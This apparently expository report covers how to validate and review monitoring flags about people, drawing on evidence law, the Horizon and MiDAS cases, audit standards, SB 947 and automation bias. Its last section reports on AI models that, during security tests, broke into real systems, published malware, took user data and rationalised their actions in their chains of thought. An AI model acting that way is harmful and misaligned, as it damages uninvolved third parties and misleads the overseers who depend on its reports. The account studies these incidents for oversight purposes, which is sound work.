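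Someone other than the monitor's builders should run the validation. Builders know which cases their system handles well, and they have reasons to hope for a good result. The validator should choose the test cases, keep them from the builders, and decide before the test which numbers to report. For low-stakes uses, someone from another department may be independent enough. A company that plans to dismiss people based on a monitor's evidence should pay for an outside validator and provide enough access to test the real system.

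### The four conditions of Rule 702

American federal courts have long had to decide whether a jury should hear evidence that it can't easily check. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets an expert witness give an opinion only if the party calling the expert shows that four conditions are more likely than not to hold. These conditions also make good questions to ask about a flag, although they don't bind an employer or online service deciding a case internally.

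1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. A flag helps if it picks out a pattern that a reader would miss. If it merely repeats a log entry that anyone can read, the investigator should use the log.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. Amazon's idle-time indicator would have trouble here if someone used it to prove idleness, since it rests on scans alone.
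3. The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it. For a monitor, most of this information would come from a validation.
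4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case. The sales manager who used security logs to show that an employee started late would fail this condition, because nobody had tested the system for lateness.

The conditions apply separately, so a good method can't make up for missing data. A judge who lets the expert testify hasn't decided that the expert is right. The other side can still challenge the opinion, and the jury can reject it.

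### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 is about witnesses, so it may not cover evidence produced by a machine. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that advises the federal judiciary on its evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Rule 702 would clearly apply if a human expert had compared the two faces, but it is unclear whether it applies when a computer compares them and an ordinary employee hands over the result.

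In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee had voted eight to one to seek comments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, but it stressed that publishing the rule implied no presumption in favour of adopting it.

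The committee then rewrote the draft. The version that Furman reported in May 2026 has five parts, which in slightly shortened form are:

- (a) The rule covers a product of artificial intelligence that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same content coming from a witness. The party must establish that the evidence "will help the trier of fact", "is based on sufficient facts or data", "is the product of reliable principles and methods" and "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case.
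- (b) The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof of everything in (a) except helpfulness.
- (c) The party must give its opponent reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair opportunity to respond.
- (d) The rule does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof. (The committee's example was distances from Google Maps.)
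- (e) Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

The committee's draft note on how judges should apply the rule is more useful to someone running a monitor than the rule itself. In it, the committee asks judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Judges should also consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about how it works. The committee also warns against "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend.

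The note recommends that judges exclude evidence in most cases where nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system learned and citing validation studies that show a low error rate. This is sensible, except that the note doesn't specify which error rate. In the session example, the false positive rate is only 0.5%, yet 98% of flags are wrong. A judge would need to know the false positive rate, the sensitivity, and how likely misconduct was before the flag.

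#### Objections to the rule

Of the 59 written public comments that arrived by the deadline, Furman counted 3 in favour without reservation, 27 in favour with changes and 27 against.

Many critics thought the rule premature. The Department of Justice told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707, because litigants had yet to offer AI evidence in court without an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and defenders would often benefit from them. Still, the defenders could point to examples, and even a few would disprove the Department's claim that the problem had yet to appear.

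Others feared that the rule would backfire. It would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). Furman records a related worry that a rule about evidence offered without an expert would give parties a way to avoid calling one. Part (b) of the new draft addresses much of this concern by normally requiring an expert, although a lot will depend on what judges regard as exceptional.

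Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) raised a more fundamental criticism of borrowing from Rule 702. It argued that judges should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms", and that the committee should write standards for machines directly. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that a separate standard would often subject one piece of evidence to two tests, because many parties will present AI output through an expert who must satisfy Rule 702 anyway. That is a good answer for a court, but an employer writing its own procedure doesn't have this problem and would do better to ask directly for sensitivity, false positive rate and precision.

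Commenters also disagreed about which machines the rule should cover. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could include emails and faxes. The Department of Justice objected to the narrower term "artificial intelligence" because many tools in common use combine AI with other technology. Owens suggested a distinction using Cellebrite, a tool that investigators use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers the owner's key contacts, the inference needs one.

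A flag from a monitoring system often combines records with inferences, so whoever checks it should separate them before deciding what to test. For a record such as "The agent opened this file at 14:02", an investigator needs to know only that the logging worked, but for an inference such as "The agent was trying to steal passwords", they need the monitor's error rates.

#### Return for further study

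On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for another round of comments. It agreed unanimously to discuss the draft, along with a draft rule on deepfakes, at a small conference in the autumn with AI experts and practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version of Rule 707 was by then more than three years from taking effect.

According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled the conference for October 2026, and the agenda included whether either rule was necessary. Adoption looks unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining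 AI. For now, American judges have to apply the existing rules when a lay witness presents a computer's conclusion.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Rule 702 requires a party that relies on an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

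Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for many losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office commonly demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases.

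A shortfall in Horizon was in effect a flag. It could result from theft, a typing mistake or a software fault, and the Post Office often made accusations without finding out which.

The law had recently made this easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal the section. It thought that the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. After the repeal took effect in April 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches, the courts relied on the older presumption that machines work.

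A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000. Before her trial, her lawyers asked for more data about the system but did not get all of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

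In 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Its faults could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

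Horizon did not have to fail often to implicate innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14,000 branches each closed their accounts 52 times a year, and that a fault produced a serious false shortfall once in every 10,000 closings. The system would be right 99.99% of the time and would still implicate about 73 innocent people a year. A jury needed to know how many large, unexplained shortfalls came from faults and how many from theft. An expert could truthfully have testified that Horizon handled nearly every transaction correctly without answering that question.

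Reform of the presumption has been slow. From January to April 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated material, and the presumption was still the law when the call for evidence closed. The ministry suggested leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs, which is close to the distinction Owens drew between copying a phone and analysing it.

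Bringing back section 69 would revive the complaint that prosecutors can't prove every computer in a case was working. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a less demanding alternative. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, error logs and any audits, and would have to prove the system reliable only if this disclosure was missing or revealed a problem. Misra's lawyers could have used those documents. An organisation that keeps proper records of its monitor's validation would have little trouble producing similar ones.

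## Checking a flag about a person

A monitor's error rates describe its flags in general, but a reviewer has to decide what one person did. The reviewer may find that the person broke a rule, find that the flag was wrong, or record that the evidence is inconclusive. Organisations easily forget the third option, and then an unconfirmed flag stays on someone's file as if it meant something. Auditors have a similar problem when a company gives them its own figures, and they have written detailed standards on how much checking is enough.

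### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of American listed companies, sets out its rules on evidence in AS 1105. Many other countries use ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of American government programmes follow the Yellow Book, which GAO publishes.

All three require evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. AS 1105 adds that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Suppose a manager has one idle-time flag against a warehouse worker and collects 40 more. If the worker's faulty scanner produced all of them, the additional flags don't help show that the worker was idle.

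The relevance of evidence depends on the question. A log showing several minutes without typing is more relevant to whether someone typed than to whether they worked. Under the auditing standard AS 1105, originals are more reliable than copies, and asking the company's staff is not usually enough by itself.

The standards differ in what they add about electronic evidence. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information that the company produced must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it. A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from someone else and gave to the auditor. The auditor must understand where it came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the controls. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025), a policy statement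 the regulator issued to help auditors follow it. Two months earlier, CAQ (2025), a trade body for American audit firms, had complained that informal discussions with the regulator's staff were "not enough".

Paragraph .10A is useful for checking flags because so much outside evidence reaches a reviewer through the employer. A phone company's call records are independent of the monitor, but if the IT department has exported them to a spreadsheet and removed the short calls, the reviewer no longer has the complete records. She should find out how the IT department made the export and compare a few entries with the phone company's bill.

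Under the current ISA 500, documents, including electronic ones, are generally more reliable than spoken statements, but the reliability of a document converted into electronic form may depend on the controls over the conversion. The IAASB is now rewriting the standard, with a definition of audit evidence that reflects "today's digital environment", according to its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*. Comments on the draft close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

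The Yellow Book requires auditors to assess whether computer-processed information is complete and accurate, even if they extracted it themselves. An investigator who pulls the logs personally can be sure that nobody altered them on the way, but can't be sure that the logging worked. The Yellow Book also treats testimony as more reliable when people can speak freely, which is a reason not to interview a worker's colleagues in front of a manager who wants to dismiss her.

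Auditing is an imperfect model for checking flags about people, though. An auditor can approve a company's accounts despite small errors if the accounts as a whole aren't misleading. A reviewer who is wrong about 2% of workers can't dismiss those errors as small, because each one affects a particular person.

### The parts of a finding

The Yellow Book lists the elements of a finding as criteria, condition, cause and effect. For a flag about a person, these are the rule, what happened, why it happened and the harm it did. Reviewers tend to neglect the cause, although it often determines whether anyone did anything wrong.

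*SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, retells a case that the BBC reported in 2018. A worker named Diallo found that his entry pass had stopped working. The company's systems then locked him out, and security staff escorted him from the building. His manager could do nothing. Three weeks later the company worked out that his previous manager, whom it had recently laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. Diallo went back to work without three weeks' pay, found that his colleagues had become distant, and eventually left. Every fact in the system was accurate, since nobody had renewed the contract, but the company would probably have kept him if someone had asked why on the first day.

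### Michigan's fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud and, in many cases, to decide that it had occurred. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When they differed, it sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the remaining seven weeks. Averaging her earnings over the quarter gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden seven weeks of pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar method to calculate debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed.

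The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. It asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could treat her as having committed fraud. The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and collected both from wages and tax refunds.

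The state later reviewed these decisions. An early check of 22,427 automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong, and this is the figure people usually quote. The fuller review covered 62,784 cases:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That means the state wrongly found fraud by roughly 44,000 people, or in that many cases. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

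The cases that reached a human may have differed from the others, so the table can't be read as an experiment. Still, a 44% error rate after human involvement is terrible. In the Yellow Book's terms, the agency had a rule against knowingly giving false information and a discrepancy that might have been real, but almost no evidence of the cause. Fraud requires intent, and silence from someone who may never have seen the question is poor evidence of intent.

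### What SB 947 requires

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", will bar employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must also direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use manager evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, or may instead use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

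When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also name a contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The act doesn't require notice before the decision.

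Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The act doesn't define "primarily", and an employer that kept no record of its other reasons for the decision will struggle to show that it had any.

The definition of an automated system covers software that uses data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but not databases or tools that manage logins. The act probably covers an idle-time score, but it would not cover the sales manager who read an employee's login times himself. It might not cover the company that locked Diallo out either, because a system that acts on an expired contract needs no analytics. Yet the Senate committee's analysis described his case as exactly what the bill was meant to address.

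### Objections from both sides

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in June that the bill covered even low-risk tools, that complying would be expensive and that any misstep would lead to "costly litigation". It also feared that the bill would discourage software that could reduce bias in decisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) records these objections. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, complained of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

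The complaint about litigation is hard to reconcile with the bill, which by then left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The point about bias is stronger, because SB 947 requires corroboration from a manager who starts from a fairly accurate monitor but not from one who dismisses someone on a hunch. The act could therefore push some employers towards acting on hunches. But a bad monitor can lead to unfair treatment of more people than a bad manager can, since it may be used in many offices and the manager has only one team.

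Other critics think the act is too weak, and its drafting history supports their view. In April, the bill required an independent investigation whenever a system's output assisted a decision. By June, it required one only when the employer relied primarily on the output, and the final version doesn't require one. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts also let workers sue and gave them a copy of 12 months of their data. Legislators cut both provisions and narrowed "worker" to "employee", which appears to leave out independent contractors such as most ride-hailing drivers.

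The blog SmarterArticles objects that the reviewer may check the system using the system's own numbers. It compares this with Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore, where Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon's lawyer had written that its system generated dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, which is close to what California will now require.

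How serious this weakness is depends on what went wrong. The Assembly committee's analysis describes delivery vans with AI cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them. A reviewer who watched the same footage the system used would still see the other car. Checking the same data can therefore catch a bad inference from a good record, but not a scanner's failure to record or work that left no trace. An auditor wouldn't call such a check corroboration, because a gap in the record affects both the original conclusion and the check.

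The fine for an employer that skips the review is also small, at $500 per violation. If the state penalised one violation in 20, the expected fine per violation would be $25, which wouldn't pay for half an hour of a competent reviewer's time. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry large employers more.

Many employers may do more than the act requires. CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, tells them in its guide *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that a manager "will need to review" evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. The act lists these only as options, but a cautious company that follows the advice will have much better evidence. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed California's new laws as a breakthrough but told Merchant (2026), in *California just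 passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there was "much more to be done".

### Automation bias

Even a careful reviewer may agree with a monitor too readily because of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer and overlook evidence that it is wrong.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, showed that it was wrong.

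Radiologists, like students, are often misled by wrong suggestions from AI. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

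Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments in which 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants, made hypothetical decisions about which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. This differs from what the other studies found but doesn't contradict them, since people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. In one experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes, although the civil servants did not show this pattern. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

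Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, found surprisingly little about automation bias in 35 systematic reviews of AI in government. They did find some evidence that officials selectively follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already suspected. This may be the greater danger for flags about workers, because the reviewer is often a manager who already has an opinion of the person.

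#### Which remedies worked

Adding a second person did not help in another cockpit experiment, where Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed problems.

Holding people accountable for their work was more effective. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when Skitka's team told them they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. Zerilli and colleagues also report that accountability seems to help, and that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy may have reduced their reliance on it in simulated trials. A reviewer should therefore see the monitor's measured precision next to each flag.

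Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the machine. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanation did. Participants tended to like the more effective designs least, so an employer that chooses review software based on its reviewers' preferences may end up with a less effective design.

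The reviewer should see the day's records first, and the monitor's label only after she has written down what she thinks happened. She will still know that every case in her queue comes from a flag. Mixing in records from unflagged staff would solve that, but she would then be reading about people whom nobody suspects. It would be better to mix in old flags that turned out to be wrong.

### An inactivity flag from start to finish

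An insurance company lets its 40 claims handlers work from home. Software records keyboard and mouse activity on their laptops, with notice, and flags any gap of more than an hour outside lunch. One week it flags a handler for three gaps, which add up to six hours:

- Monday, 10:05 to 12:05
- Wednesday, 13:30 to 16:00
- Thursday, 14:00 to 15:30

The reviewer first writes down the rule, so that she can't choose one later to fit the flag. The staff handbook requires handlers to work their contracted hours and to record any absence of more than 30 minutes, but it doesn't require them to type. She then asks how common such gaps are, without asking for names, and learns that 26 of the 40 handlers had at least one that week.

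The IT department's update log shows that the laptop restarted at 10:04 on Monday and that the monitoring software didn't start again until 12:05. The claims system, which runs on a separate server, shows that the handler settled two claims between those times. The flag was wrong, and the reviewer reports the fault because other laptops received the same update.

The phone company's records show that the handler spoke to a claimant from 13:35 to 14:45 on Wednesday. She tells the reviewer that she then read a 140-page medical report on paper. Her assessment, filed at 9:20 the next morning, cites pages from throughout the report. She clearly read it, but she could have done so on Wednesday evening, so the reviewer records the remaining 80 minutes as not established.

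The records for Thursday contain no calls and no work in the claims system. The handler missed a team meeting at 14:30 and didn't answer her supervisor's message until 15:35. She says she had to collect her sick son from school and forgot to record the absence. The reviewer could ask for proof from the school, but accepts the explanation because nothing contradicts it and proof would make little difference to the outcome.

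Her written finding is short:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Rule | Handlers must record any absence of more than 30 minutes. |
| Facts | On Thursday the handler was away from about 14:00 to 15:30 and did not record it. |
| Cause | She collected a sick child from school and forgot. |
| Effect | She missed one meeting, and the company paid for 90 minutes that she did not work. The reviewer found no harm to a customer. |
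| Evidence | The meeting's attendance list, the supervisor's message and the handler's own account. The activity log is consistent with them. |
| Not upheld | Monday: the monitor was not running. Wednesday: she was on the phone for 70 minutes, and the evidence does not establish what she did for the other 80. |

The finding covers one and a half of the six hours. A reviewer who had only reread the activity log would have confirmed all three gaps, and SB 947 seems to allow an employer to treat that review as corroboration.

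These checks might take two hours, which is reasonable if the company is considering discipline. If it only wants to know whether the handler is all right, her supervisor can phone her.

### Signs of empty review

Some reviews are only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the decisions, but the court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Among other things, the court wanted to know what the staff were qualified to judge and whether they had influenced the result.

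An outsider can look for several signs:

- Reviewers approve flags in seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its software had marked for refusal. (Cigna disputed the report.) The workload alone can reveal this, since someone with 300 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each.
- The file contains nothing except the monitor's output, or the reviewer's reasons repeat the monitor's wording.
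- Reviewers can't open the underlying records, don't know what triggers a flag, or need a manager's permission to dismiss one but not to uphold one.
- Nobody ever records "not established".
- Reviewers almost never reverse a flag.

A low reversal rate can be appropriate if the monitor is very precise, so the organisation should compare the rate with the precision it measured in validation. If 46 out of every 100 flags are correct and reviewers uphold 98, at least 52 of the flags they uphold are wrong, which is more than half.

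California's privacy regulations contain a better test of human involvement than SB 947, which leaves them in force. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer can check for that authority by asking for an example of a flag that a reviewer dismissed against a manager's wishes.

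A more direct test is to slip flags known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers uphold. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. The employer should tell reviewers that it plants false flags, and make sure that none can ever reach anyone's personnel file.

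## Checking a flag about an AI system

Someone investigating an AI agent can restart the model from a saved point in its work, change one detail, and see whether it does the same thing again, which an employer can't do with a human employee. Anthropic did this many times in 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its inquiry is probably the most detailed public example of checking what an AI system did and why, but the company initially got an important conclusion wrong.

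Each test gave a model a fictional company to attack and a secret to steal from it. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and didn't list the systems it could attack.

### Searching for incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing.

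This search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so preparing for the outside review had already improved the investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. At five minutes per transcript, a person would have needed more than 400 working years to review the 9.2 million.

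Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked, but a search with a sensitivity of only 47% would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find. The second search was still much better than the first because it did not depend on knowing which runs had internet access.

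The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How its chain of thought described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into one unrelated organisation's system, then stopped. | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name |
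| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data. | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information. | Part of the exercise |

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The models had been told in their prompts that they were offline, so on Anthropic's account they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they were attacking were not real. The main evidence for this belief was that the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their chains of thought.

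The July account already contained some evidence against this. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, although it still hadn't settled how much the models knew. In September it withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide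 what they did.

A second July conclusion also turned out to be weak. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic took this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to 10 further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of 10 actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped within $n$ stretches is

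$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^n$$

which reaches about one half after 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the stretches aren't independent, because a model that has explained away one warning will explain away the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was more careful about a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the open-source project of someone who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when AISI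 disclosed this on 4 August, it said it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

Anthropic could have done the same without delaying its disclosure. The affected organisations urgently needed to know that someone had taken their passwords. A first report could have set out the facts and recorded the cause as not established, since the organisations didn't need a theory of what Claude believed.

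### Chain of thought as testimony

A model's chain of thought is usually better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterwards. But a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour, and what it does write may be a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

Anthropic classified how Mythos 5 had described the results of its actions in the transcript. The model treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real. It clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1%. Researchers then showed each result to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the history of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real.

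Part of this gap may come from the question, since the copies had to answer it and the original run didn't. But that can't explain why the original run described most of the evidence as simulated. The model could identify a real system when asked, but mostly failed to do so during its task.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that a software project's owner must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude also keep such files, so the file doesn't show whether the owner is a human or an AI. Every invalid justification the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, so this is good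 evidence of bias.

### Asking the model about itself

Investigators can also pause a saved run at any point, insert a question and collect as many answers as they like. Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 at many points in a run whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, that share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

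The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The share acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. Operators therefore have some reason to doubt the answers that a system expects them to see.

When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When questioned, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the estimate to 2% or less without new evidence.

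A follow-up question can change an AI system's account of what it did. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of answers. When they then asked who exactly had given permission and whether this covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. An interviewer would have recorded an honest mistake after the first question, but something like a confession after both. Neither answer is good evidence of what the model had believed during the attack, because the second question strongly suggests its own answer. Anthropic acknowledges that wording influenced the results.

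### Rerunning the model with altered evidence

Rerunning avoids this problem because it measures what a model does without relying on the model's explanation. Researchers cut a transcript just before an important decision, change one piece of evidence, let the model continue from there repeatedly, and count how often it takes the harmful action. A second model often simulates the computers that the model being tested is attacking, so the attack doesn't reach a real system.

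Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing its package. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because correcting a mistaken belief should have reduced the attacks if that belief had been the main cause.

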